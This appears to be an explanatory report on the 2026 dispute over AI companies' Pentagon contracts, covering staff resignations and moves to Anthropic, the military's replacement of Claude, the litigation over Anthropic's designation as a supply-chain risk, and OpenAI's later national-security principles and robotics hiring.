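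| Hitzig, February 2026 | Advertising in ChatGPT | Content, and distrust of later decisions | Little | Not public | No known change |
| Kalinowski, March 2026 | A rushed Pentagon agreement | Mostly process | None | Not public | No known change to the terms |

### Whether to resign or stay

The main argument for resigning is that it makes a criticism more credible, because a person who gives up a good job or a lot of money to make one probably believes it. Jacob Coxon, a researcher, resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 over the dangers of advanced AI. He had been there four months and left two months before his equity would have vested. He told Axios that he no longer had "anything to gain by juicing up Anthropic's valuation", which answered the suspicion that AI researchers exaggerate the power of their products to make their shares more valuable. His resignation post had more than 115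 million views, compared with seven million for Kalinowski's.

A personal sacrifice is evidence that someone is sincere, but not that they are right, so Coxon could be sincere and still mistaken about the risk. It's hard to tell how much Kalinowski sacrificed, because she has not disclosed what equity she gave up, and an engineer with her record could expect other job offers. However, her complaint needed less support than most because Altman had already admitted that OpenAI rushed.

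People who stay keep their access to information and a chance to influence the next decision, and neither Brundage nor Leike thought that everyone who shared his concerns should resign. Brundage accepted that he would lose some information by leaving, and he advised most people who had the chance to work at OpenAI to take it, especially in safety and security roles. But he thought policy research was more often better done from outside, where readers would not suspect him of serving the company. Leike told the colleagues he was leaving that he was counting on them to change OpenAI's culture.

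Employees can voice concerns publicly without resigning. Fortune (2026) reported that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly wrote that "Jacob is correct here" about the dangers, and kept his job. In July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of leading AI companies, including Anthropic co-founders and OpenAI's chief scientist, asked the US government to support tools for "deliberately pacing" AI development (Fortune, 2026). Such statements can make a resignation more persuasive, because people who still have access to the evidence confirm what the person leaving has said.

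The 2 March amendment is the best evidence from OpenAI that employees can influence the company by staying. OpenAI announced it while employees were protesting and before anyone is known to have resigned. Outsiders were protesting too, so the amendment can't be attributed to employees alone, but the timing shows that nobody had to resign for the company to change the agreement's text.

Turner's experience is the best evidence against relying on influence from inside. In *Why I Left Google DeepMind*, he recounts arguing his case over lunch with Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, and proposing a framework that the company never evaluated. Senior managers insisted that Google would not give in to the Pentagon, but the company then signed. Internal dissent can also be risky. Leopold Aschenbrenner, another member of OpenAI's Superalignment team, said the company fired him in 2024 after he sent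 the board a memo about weak security. OpenAI denied that his concerns were the reason.

The argument for staying can also justify too much. Many people at Anthropic defend building powerful AI on the ground that its rivals would be less responsible. Coxon said he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to stay ahead, but he thought fear of OpenAI and China was sometimes excessive and helped justify continuing. People who reason this way can find a reason to stay after almost any decision, because they can always imagine a worse company or a worse replacement. Deciding in advance what would make them resign guards against this.

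The case for leaving was fairly strong for Kalinowski. She had little influence over the agreement, so she gave up little there by resigning, and her resignation brought her objection to far more people than an internal complaint would have. But she did give up influence over robotics. If the Pentagon had later asked OpenAI for robots, it would have been useful to have a senior hardware engineer who cared about lethal autonomy take part in the discussions.

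## Moves from OpenAI to Anthropic in 2026

Four days before Kalinowski resigned, a more senior colleague, Max Schwarzer, announced that he was leaving OpenAI for Anthropic. Schwarzer was vice president of research and head of post-training, the stage in which a model that has already learned from text learns to follow instructions and reason through problems. His team had delivered GPT-5 and several later models, according to The Times of India's *OpenAI VP leaves hours after Sam Altman's Pentagon deal, joins Anthropic*.

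That headline gets the timing wrong. *VP of Research Max Schwarzer Departs for Anthropic Amidst Pentagon Contract Controversy* (2026) dates Schwarzer's post on X to 3 March, days after Altman announced the agreement on the night of 27 February. "Hours after" would fit only the 2 March amendment. The same source also places him in a "values-driven migration" from OpenAI, a phrase it credits to unnamed analysts.

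Schwarzer gave reasons related to work and colleagues. exchange4media's *OpenAI’s VP of Research Max Schwarzer joins Anthropic* (2026) quotes his post, in which he said he was "incredibly proud" of his work at OpenAI and wanted to "get back into the weeds in RL research". In RL, or reinforcement learning, a model learns from scores on its attempts at tasks. He gave up a management job to join Anthropic as a member of technical staff, which fits his wish to return to research. He added that many of the people he most trusted had joined Anthropic over the last couple of years, a period that began long before the Pentagon dispute.

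Schwarzer's post didn't mention the Pentagon, but it said he looked forward to supporting his friends at Anthropic "at this important time". On 3 March Anthropic was a day away from receiving the formal letter that designated it a supply chain risk, so he may have been expressing sympathy. He may also have meant only that AI was advancing quickly. Senior people seldom find a new employer and resign within four days, so he had probably been considering the move before OpenAI signed. The agreement could have affected his timing or removed a last doubt, but there is no good evidence that he left because of it. A week later, Kalinowski was the only person Fortune named as having left over the controversy.

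### Kalinowski's new job

Kalinowski's move is less well documented. 钟 reported on 11 August that she had joined Anthropic that month. An unsigned Daily News item, *Former OpenAI Robotics Head Caitlin Kalinowski Joins Anthropic*, adds that she joined as a technical staff member "to conduct research". Neither she nor Anthropic appears to have announced the move. It probably happened, since 钟 refers to reporting by The Information and Fortune, but the evidence for her job description is much weaker.

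Even if the description is right, it reveals little, because "member of technical staff" is as broad a title at Anthropic as at OpenAI. Anthropic gave it to Holden Karnofsky, the husband of its president, when it hired him to help craft safety strategy (Mathews and Goldman, 2025). Ross Nordeen, a co-founder of xAI, received the same title in May 2026, according to CRN's *Anthropic’s 5 Huge Hires From OpenAI, Google, Microsoft And xAI In 2026*. The term "research" is no more precise, since The Org's profile *Caitlin Kalinowski* placed her on OpenAI's research team, yet OpenAI said in March that she was not a researcher.

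Anthropic sold no robots when she arrived, but it had been interested in them for at least a year. In August 2025 it asked employees who weren't robotics experts to make a four-legged robot perform various tasks. A team with Claude's help did much better than a team without it. Ilie, Freeman and Troy (2026) returned to the experiment in June 2026 in *Project Fetch*. Claude Opus 4.7, working alone, was about 20 times faster than the fastest human team at the tasks people had completed, but they cautioned that language models were still far from having solved robotics.

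On 27 August, weeks after Kalinowski's reported hiring, Anthropic released an early version of a standard that lets AI agents operate equipment such as microscopes and robotic arms. Forlini's *Anthropic makes first move into physical AI with universal standard* (2026) treated the release as the company's entry into physical AI. Kalinowski probably did not start the project. It was ready for outside laboratories by the end of the month she joined, and Anthropic's *Previewing the Model Hardware Standard* (2026) says it grew out of a collaboration with a biology research campus.

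Another project, closer to her trade, is Anthropic's *Claude can design electronic prototypes from start to finish*, published in November 2026. It describes how Claude designed a speakerphone, a voice-assistant hub and a handheld virtual pet, all of which worked as prototypes without any fixes to their circuitry. An engineer who has taken laptops and headsets into mass production could help test and improve that ability, because a working prototype may still be difficult or expensive to manufacture. Nothing public connects her to either project, but they make it easier to see why Anthropic would want her.

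Anthropic's other hardware hiring is less relevant. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Taps Google Chip Veteran as Part of Push Into Hardware* (2026) is about an engineer who joined the team responsible for computing power, and designing data center processors has little in common with designing a headset.

### What the move says about March

The timing is evidence against the idea that Kalinowski used the Pentagon agreement as a pretext for leaving to join a rival. Schwarzer named his new employer in the post announcing his departure, whereas Kalinowski said in March that she was taking a little time, and she reportedly started at Anthropic about five months later. It is hard to see why she would have waited so long if she already had an offer in March, though she may have thought of Anthropic as a possible employer even then.

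Kalinowski hasn't said that she joined Anthropic because it had stood up for her principles, though her admirers could draw that conclusion. Anthropic had held out for written limits, while she thought OpenAI had announced its agreement before defining its guardrails, so someone with her complaint would have good reason to prefer Anthropic. But she may have had other reasons too. Her choice in August also reflected five more months of news and whatever offers she had received, so it is weak evidence of what she was thinking when she resigned.

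Her move to Anthropic also doesn't show that she had turned against military work, since the company's dispute with the Pentagon was over guardrails, not access to its models. Constantin (2026) reported this in *Anthropic* from emails released in court. If in August she still followed her rule against working for makers of lethal technology, she evidently didn't apply it to Anthropic, whose model had reportedly helped plan strikes on Iran.

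### Who else moved

Some of the others who moved to Anthropic can't have left OpenAI over the February agreement. Andrea Vallone, who had led OpenAI's research on how ChatGPT should respond to users in distress, joined Anthropic in January, weeks before OpenAI signed. Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, joined Anthropic's pre-training team in May, according to Axios' *OpenAI co-founder Andrej Karpathy joins Anthropic* (2026). Pre-training is the long first stage in which a model acquires its general knowledge. Karpathy had left OpenAI well before the agreement.

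Clive Chan's case is more informative because he came directly from OpenAI and explained why he moved. Chan, the second person hired for the OpenAI hardware team that designs its AI chips, announced in early June that he had joined Anthropic. According to 智东西's *突发！OpenAI芯片元老加入Anthropic* (2026), he said he didn't believe there was a better chip design team in the world than the one he was leaving, but he couldn't shake the urge to climb a new mountain from the bottom. He said Anthropic's values had impressed him, along with its talent and ambition, but he didn't mention the Pentagon in the remarks 智东西 reported.

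OpenAI also hired from Anthropic. In February Altman announced that Dylan Scandinaro, who had worked on safety at Anthropic, would become OpenAI's head of preparedness, responsible for its work on severe risks from its models. OpenAI also recruited Noam Shazeer from Google and, reportedly, rehired Lilian Weng from the start-up Thinking Machines, according to Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem* (2026). Moves to Anthropic don't always last. OpenAI co-founder John Schulman went there in 2024 and had left for Thinking Machines by the following February, according to Goldman's *OpenAI cofounder John Schulman is joining Mira Murati’s startup* (2025).

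Nobody outside the companies has a reliable count. 钟 put the number at about 50 researchers and engineers who had left OpenAI for Anthropic or Meta in the past year, without separating the two destinations. Keenable's *Frontier AI Researcher Moves Since 2025*, an automated tally of press reports, found 41 direct moves between seven leading AI companies from January 2025 to late August 2026. Meta was the destination for 24 of them, and only 14 of the 41 took place in 2026. The tally includes only people prominent enough to make the news, and its total varies from run to run, so it can't show whether the Pentagon agreement changed anything.

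### The eight-to-one figure

Articles about these moves often repeat that engineers are eight times more likely to leave OpenAI for Anthropic than to move the other way. The venture capital firm SignalFire (2025) published the figure in a report on 20 May 2025, and Fortune (2025) helped spread it two weeks later. For Google DeepMind, the ratio was nearly 11 to 1 in Anthropic's favor.

SignalFire used a database that tracks more than 650 million people. Its figures on how long staff stay at the AI companies cover 2023 and 2024 and come from LinkedIn profiles, which people write themselves and may not keep up to date. The ratio probably comes from the same data, but SignalFire didn't report how many engineers had moved in either direction. Eight to one could mean 80 people against 10, or 8 against 1, in which case one more departure from Anthropic would have halved the ratio.

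It is also unclear whether the ratio accounts for the size of the two companies, because SignalFire didn't explain the calculation. "More likely" suggests a rate per engineer, but if eight to one is a plain count of people, part of it may reflect OpenAI's larger staff. For example, if OpenAI had four times as many engineers as Anthropic, and engineers at both were equally likely to switch, four would move to Anthropic for every one who moved to OpenAI. SignalFire did warn that "some of that's expected", because Anthropic was "the hot new startup".

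SignalFire published the ratio nine months before OpenAI signed with the Pentagon, so the ratio can't measure a reaction to the agreement. Later writers have obscured the timing. 钟 attributed the figure to a SignalFire report of February 2026, the month of the agreement, which would make it look like new evidence. Stansberry Research's *What the Mass Talent Exodus Could Mean for the Future of AI*, an investment newsletter, correctly named the 2025 report but said that OpenAI's employees are "now" eight times more likely to leave for Anthropic.

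Later in 2025, SignalFire found that Anthropic was hiring 2.68 engineers for each one it lost, compared with 2.18 at OpenAI, according to OODA Loop's *Anthropic’s Quiet Edge in the AI Talent War*. That gap is much smaller than eight to one, but it includes engineers arriving from and leaving for all employers. SignalFire (2026), published in June, covers both companies but gives no new ratio for movement between them, so it is unknown whether the flow from OpenAI to Anthropic grew after February 2026.

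### Values, money and the work itself

The evidence that values motivated these moves is mostly what people have said. Chan mentioned values, Schwarzer wrote about trust, and Kalinowski had left OpenAI over a question of principle. This evidence is weak because few people cite better pay when they announce a new job. The older figures can't separate values from other motives either. In SignalFire's data, 80% of Anthropic's staff were still there after two years, compared with 67% at OpenAI, which might reflect loyalty to Anthropic's mission. But Google's DeepMind kept 78%, so a company can retain staff without Anthropic's reputation for principle.

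Pay influences where people in this industry work. When several staff members left Thinking Machines for OpenAI in January 2026, a former OpenAI researcher told Fortune (2026) that some were being offered "insane packages" to return. Axios reported that some researchers want shares in Anthropic or OpenAI before the companies go public. A source also told Axios that Dario Amodei was concerned about new recruits joining Anthropic for the money rather than the mission, which suggests that values did not explain most of the hiring. However, Amodei had refused to match the salaries Meta was offering in 2025, according to TechRepublic's *Highest Staff Retention Rate of AI Giants is This Startup*, so people who wanted only the highest pay could go elsewhere.

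Expected share gains explain the early moves better than the late ones. Anthropic was worth $60 billion in February 2025, according to Mathews and Goldman, and close to $1 trillion by July 2026, according to CRN. That is about a sixteenfold increase, although each share would have gained less because Anthropic issued new ones. For someone who joined in August 2026 to see the same growth, Anthropic would have to be worth roughly $16 trillion. Kalinowski may have been very well paid, but she joined too late to expect a gain like the one that could have tempted people a year and a half earlier.

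The work on offer best explains the moves by Schwarzer, who gave up a vice presidency for hands-on research, and Chan, who wanted to build something from scratch again. Researchers also told Axios that they cared about computing power and influence over what a company builds.

It fits Kalinowski less well. She had said in March that she would stay in "physical AI", and an engineer with her record could presumably have joined a company that already made robots, which Anthropic did not. Perhaps she wanted to help start its hardware work, which would be a larger opportunity than joining an established team. But if the job itself was not the obvious choice for her, the company's character is more likely to have been part of the attraction. This is the best argument that values influenced her move, but it is only an inference, because she has not publicly explained why she chose Anthropic.

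## OpenAI's military work and robotics program from March to December 2026

When Kalinowski resigned, OpenAI's models were not yet running on the Pentagon's classified networks, and the US military was using Claude in its war with Iran. On 17 March, Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said it would take more than a month even to start moving those operations off Anthropic's tools, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (2026). He said engineers had begun work on several replacements. The department was considering OpenAI's GPT and xAI's Grok, according to eWeek's *Pentagon Seeks Anthropic Alternatives Amid $200M Contract Dispute*.

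### Replacing Claude

The Pentagon had started testing other models at the beginning of March, three days after Hegseth declared Anthropic a supply chain risk. A senior official told Bloomberg that it wanted to know which models 25 of its "power users" liked best, in a report carried by The Star as *Pentagon tests rival AI models in race to replace Anthropic* (2026). The models came from OpenAI, Google and xAI, according to Tech Times' *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (2026), a June article that retells the Bloomberg report. Tech Times thought these companies had an advantage because their models were more permissive than Claude. That is plausible given what Hegseth had demanded, but Tech Times cited no test results, and a survey of 25 users' preferences would not measure how often each model refused a request or got an answer wrong.

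On 1 May the Pentagon announced agreements to put AI from eight companies on its classified networks. The companies were OpenAI, Google, SpaceX (which now includes xAI), Microsoft, Amazon Web Services, NVIDIA, Oracle and the start-up Reflection. The agreements cover secret networks and the most highly classified ones. A spokesperson said in Breaking Defense's *Pentagon clears 8 tech firms to deploy their AI* (2026) that some of the companies already had contracts and others were still settling the details. The Pentagon did not say when the models would be available or what it would pay.

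It is not public exactly when OpenAI's models began classified work. On the day of the announcement, Washington Examiner's *Pentagon signs deal with six top AI companies for classified work* (2026) reported that the department had already deployed OpenAI's tools for "military scenarios", but did not specify a classified network. Based on Stanley's estimate, the changeover probably started no earlier than mid-April. Michael said on 10 September that all the Maven work had moved away from Anthropic "months ago", and that Maven's users had tried newer versions of ChatGPT. OpenAI's models therefore probably started classified work between mid-April and the summer.

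Michael also told reporters that day that the department had moved about 90% of its classified AI workload away from Anthropic and would move the rest by the end of the month, according to Claims Journal's *Top Pentagon Official Rejects Anthropic Researcher's AI Warning* (2026), a reprint of a Bloomberg report. He did not say how much of the work OpenAI had taken over. It is also unclear whether the 90% refers to users, requests, whole programs or something else.

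The changeover from Claude was slower than planned. On 6 March the Pentagon's chief information officer ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), a summary of a court opinion. When that period ended on 2 September, about a tenth of the work was apparently still on Claude, although the litigation may have extended the deadline. A department that needs more than six months to replace a model would have a strong reason to resist if OpenAI tried to end its contract suddenly.

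In August The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that the Pentagon had exempted the NSA from its ban on Anthropic's products. Senior NSA officials had argued that without Anthropic's Mythos model it would be much harder to find and fix weaknesses in the Pentagon's own systems. Officials were also testing whether Mythos could break into well-protected foreign networks. OpenAI said that the NSA, among other agencies, would not use its services, but Mythos's hacking ability is enough to explain the exemption without that.

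OpenAI's product on unclassified systems is called ChatGPT Mil. An official quoted in Nextgov's *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today* (2026) preferred ChatGPT Mil for "text-based work" and Google's Gemini for searching.

### The terms other companies accepted

The eight companies agreed to "lawful operational use" of their technology, according to the press release quoted in DefenseScoop's *DOD expands its classified AI work with 8 companies* (2026). This wording is close to the "all lawful purposes" OpenAI had accepted in February. Lauren Kahn, a former Pentagon adviser now at Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, told DefenseScoop that the expansion was "necessary and, frankly, inevitable". She thought that comparing answers from several models might teach staff not to trust any one model too much, but said the department would also have to train staff against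 automation bias.

The press release doesn't specify which companies obtained written limits. Google's terms mention domestic mass surveillance and autonomous weapons, as OpenAI's do, but the public can't compare the full contracts. Congress had no better information in July, according to a letter to Hegseth in which Senator Elizabeth Warren wrote that the department had given no contract details beyond the "lawful operational use" standard, although she had asked for more in March (Warren, 2026). She requested the full text of all eight agreements by 20 July.

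Several of her questions concerned gaps that critics had found in OpenAI's terms. She asked whether OpenAI's contract language was the same on 1 May as on 28 February, and whether the Pentagon had offered any company narrower terms that it had not offered Anthropic. She also asked whether the contracts allowed "incidental, non-targeted surveillance" and whether the department used AI to analyze commercially acquired data.

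OpenAI evidently believed its limits had survived the May agreement, because in July it described them as part of its existing work with the department. That is harder to reconcile with Michael's statement in September that if the Pentagon was going to use software, it needed it "for all lawful purposes, in an unconstrained way". Michael had negotiated OpenAI's agreement, so he knew the company claimed to have contractual limits. He was defending the break with Anthropic and may have been speaking imprecisely. But if he meant this literally, he thought OpenAI's limits added nothing to the law, which is how the critics had feared the Pentagon would interpret them.

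### The litigation over Anthropic's designation

Anthropic won one of its two cases against the government and lost the other. In August, Judge Rita Lin in California ruled that the government had acted from "a desire to make a public example out of Anthropic". She found no reason to believe that the company would sabotage its model. Her decision was still in effect a month later, according to ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026).

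The other case concerned a 2018 law on the security of government purchases. On 25 September a panel of the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, ruled that the law allowed the Pentagon to exclude Claude. Judge Katsas, joined by Judge Rao, found "ample support" for the department's view that Claude was a national security risk. ABC News reported that the majority relied on Claude's built-in restrictions and the unresolved contract dispute, which could make the model unreliable in military operations. The majority also rejected Anthropic's free speech and due process claims. Judge Henderson dissented, arguing that the law was not aimed at "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions".

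Anthropic asked the D.C. Circuit on 13 October to reconsider its ruling, arguing that it would let the government punish American companies for refusing Pentagon demands (Law360, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). Morse (2026) writes that the full court will probably rehear the case, because it has reversed panels that sided with the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*). Three cases are not many, and Anthropic could still lose a rehearing. The designation under the 2018 law still stood as of 20 November, when Morse wrote.

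The panel's reasoning could also affect OpenAI, whose main protection is a safety stack that can block requests. CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), by a technology trade group, argues that the ruling widened the range of conduct that counts as a supply chain risk and left contractors uncertain. If one of OpenAI's classifiers blocked a lawful request during an operation, the Pentagon could similarly call the system unreliable. OpenAI is in a safer position than Anthropic was because the Pentagon accepted its safeguards when it signed. But OpenAI now has a reason to avoid a serious quarrel over a refusal, since that would create the kind of unresolved dispute that counted against Anthropic.

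### OpenAI's July principles

On 8 July OpenAI published principles for its national security and law enforcement work. It had consulted employees from research, safety, policy and other teams, held listening sessions across the company, and brought in David Kris, a national security expert, to help run the process. OpenAI's *Our approach to government and national security partnerships* (2026) says that the principles apply to its existing work with the Department of War.

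OpenAI now promised a "set process" for judging each proposed use, in which earlier decisions would guide later ones, as in case law. This was the company's most direct response to what Kalinowski had called "a governance concern", although OpenAI did not present it as a reply to her. OpenAI did not specify who would make the decisions or whether anyone could veto them. It promised to share what it learned with its employees, as far as secrecy allowed, but not with the public. Neither July document mentions the working group that was to follow the February agreement.

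The principles are weaker on weapons than the red line OpenAI announced in February, which ruled out any use of its technology "to direct autonomous weapons systems". They require "appropriate human judgment" over the use of force, but this "does not require a human decision on every discrete system action". People need only make informed decisions about the conditions of use, including the type of target, area and duration. The tank-hunting drone that Horowitz described could meet that standard.

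OpenAI called the February restrictions "consistent with" the new principles. That is true only if the red line doesn't count a weapon working within a commander's limits as autonomous, a qualification OpenAI did not make when it announced the red line. OpenAI has now accepted the looser of the two readings of Kalinowski's phrase, in which a human may authorize a class of attacks.

The principles call for human judgment that is "meaningful in practice, not merely formal", and warn that reviewers may defer to a system or lack the time to check it. They also require "heightened scrutiny" of systems that automate much of the targeting process. This goes further than the published contract language, which doesn't specify how much time or information the person approving an attack must have.

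The surveillance rule protects everyone within a government's jurisdiction, including foreign students on temporary visas, whom the 2 March amendment leaves out. But it covers only mass surveillance, whereas the amendment also covers surveillance of an individual. The rule explicitly includes analysis as well as collection, which would help OpenAI if a Pentagon lawyer claimed that studying purchased records is not surveillance. However, it bans only "unauthorized or unconstrained" activity, so the lawyer could reply that the Pentagon had authorized and limited the work.

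The principles also don't meet Kalinowski's standard of judicial oversight. OpenAI promises not to help a government evade legally required oversight, but it doesn't ask for a court order when the law doesn't require one. The principles are company policy, so OpenAI can revise them without the Pentagon's consent, and the Pentagon doesn't have to follow them unless the contract contains the same limits.

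### Yager, Zier and Driscoll

Sarah Yager became OpenAI's first human rights and responsible deployment lead in June, with a focus on military uses. OpenAI had approached her shortly after signing the February agreement. According to Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI's Human Rights Lead*, she told an audience in New York that she had hesitated to accept because she suspected the company might want her for its image. She said questions about how the military would use AI in targeting kept her up at night.

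Yager said she brought in international experts to prompt the models about "really high stakes engagements". After seeing the answers, engineers adjusted the models so that they would respond properly to questions about the laws of war. She said nobody had done this before, which implies that OpenAI agreed to supply the Pentagon before testing its models this way. Forlini did not report whether the adjusted models are the ones running on classified networks.

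There is much less evidence that Caroline Zier, a former deputy chief of staff to the secretary of defense, decides what the military may do with OpenAI's models. The claim comes from the headline of Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which mostly announces a conference the outlet was about to hold. The text describes her as OpenAI's lead for national security strategic initiatives and does not mention her setting any limits. She may well help apply the July principles, since her job covers the same field, but the article doesn't show that she does.

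On 2 November OpenAI announced that it was hiring Dan Driscoll, a former secretary of the Army, as senior counselor for national security modernization. OpenAI said Driscoll will advise the company and its partners, especially US allies, on how to use AI for national security, and will explain the needs of national security institutions to OpenAI's own teams. His main task is evidently to help governments use more AI, though OpenAI's description of the role also includes "responsible use".

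Driscoll had left the Pentagon two months earlier, after widely reported clashes with Hegseth over promotions and the scale of modernization. In government he had promoted cheap battlefield drones, which Kalinowski also favored in her May interview. In *OpenAI’s hiring of former Army Secretary just 2 months after Pentagon resignation*, Rogelberg (2026) quoted Gwanhoo Lee of American University, who saw the appointment as part of a trend toward hiring senior officials to win government business. Lee also thought it could raise conflict-of-interest concerns.

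That trend began before the February agreement. Paul Nakasone, a retired general who had directed the NSA, joined OpenAI's board in June 2024, five months before Kalinowski joined the company. Later that year, OpenAI began working with Anduril on defenses against drones, and Kalinowski remained at the company.

### Evidence on Kalinowski's two lines

No public evidence shows that the Pentagon has used OpenAI's models to watch Americans without judicial oversight or to kill without human authorization. There is also no public case of an OpenAI safeguard stopping such a use, or of the company threatening to end the contract over one. Because the work is classified, the lack of public evidence is only a weak reason to think such uses haven't happened.

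The US military nearly boarded a Chinese ship in the Middle East earlier in 2026, after intelligence indicated it was carrying parts for nuclear weapons. Officials called off the operation when they found that an AI chatbot used by an analyst had misidentified the cargo, according to The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026), an agency report on a CNN story. One of CNN's four anonymous sources said the intelligence report "almost started a war".

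The agency report does not identify the chatbot. It could have been Claude, which the military was still using in the region in March. The incident didn't cross either of Kalinowski's lines, because people made the decisions and caught the mistake. But it shows the limits of human authorization as a safeguard, since an officer can approve every step and still act on a model's error.

Outside the contracts, few rules would stop the Pentagon from crossing the second line. Warren noted that no law prohibits the department from using lethal autonomous weapons. The main American rule on these weapons remains the Pentagon's own directive, which the president ordered it to update in June. On 21 November, governments at a UN conference in Geneva agreed to start drafting international rules but did not decide whether these would be binding, according to The Science Diplomat. The Pentagon is also planning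 an Autonomous Warfare Command to bring its drone programs together, and an internal memo of 30 November sets a target of 1 October 2027 for the command to start operating.

### Robotics after Kalinowski

OpenAI said in March that it did not plan to replace Kalinowski, and no successor with her responsibilities is publicly known. The hardware work continued under Aditya Ramesh, who was still leading the robotics division in September. Cross (2026), in *OpenAI Offers Robotics Engineers Base Salaries Up to $500K*, counted 27 open robotics jobs that month, up from 11 in May. They included jobs designing actuators and circuit boards and writing the software that controls a robot's electronics. OpenAI may therefore have spread some of Kalinowski's duties among several new employees, though the listings don't prove it.

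The best-paid post, with a base salary of up to $500,000, was for an engineer to build systems for moving and processing robot training data. OpenAI also wanted people to run "data collection facilities".

Cross is not a strong source, because Cross attributes the closure of the first program to hardware constraints, whereas Wojciech Zaremba, who led it, mainly blamed the lack of data. Huxiu also counted 27 posts, so the September figure is probably right, but the May figure depends on Cross alone. Old totals are hard to check because OpenAI's job pages change as the company fills or withdraws posts. Even if both numbers are correct, they measure how many people OpenAI wanted to hire, not how many it had. A team can have 27 vacancies because it is growing quickly or because it can't find the engineers it needs.

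Altman named data centers and similar sites as the first places for OpenAI's robots, and homes as a later goal. Cross mentioned no military customer. Shao reported that OpenAI disbanded the separate team in November, before it could deliver on those plans and two months after Cross counted its vacancies.
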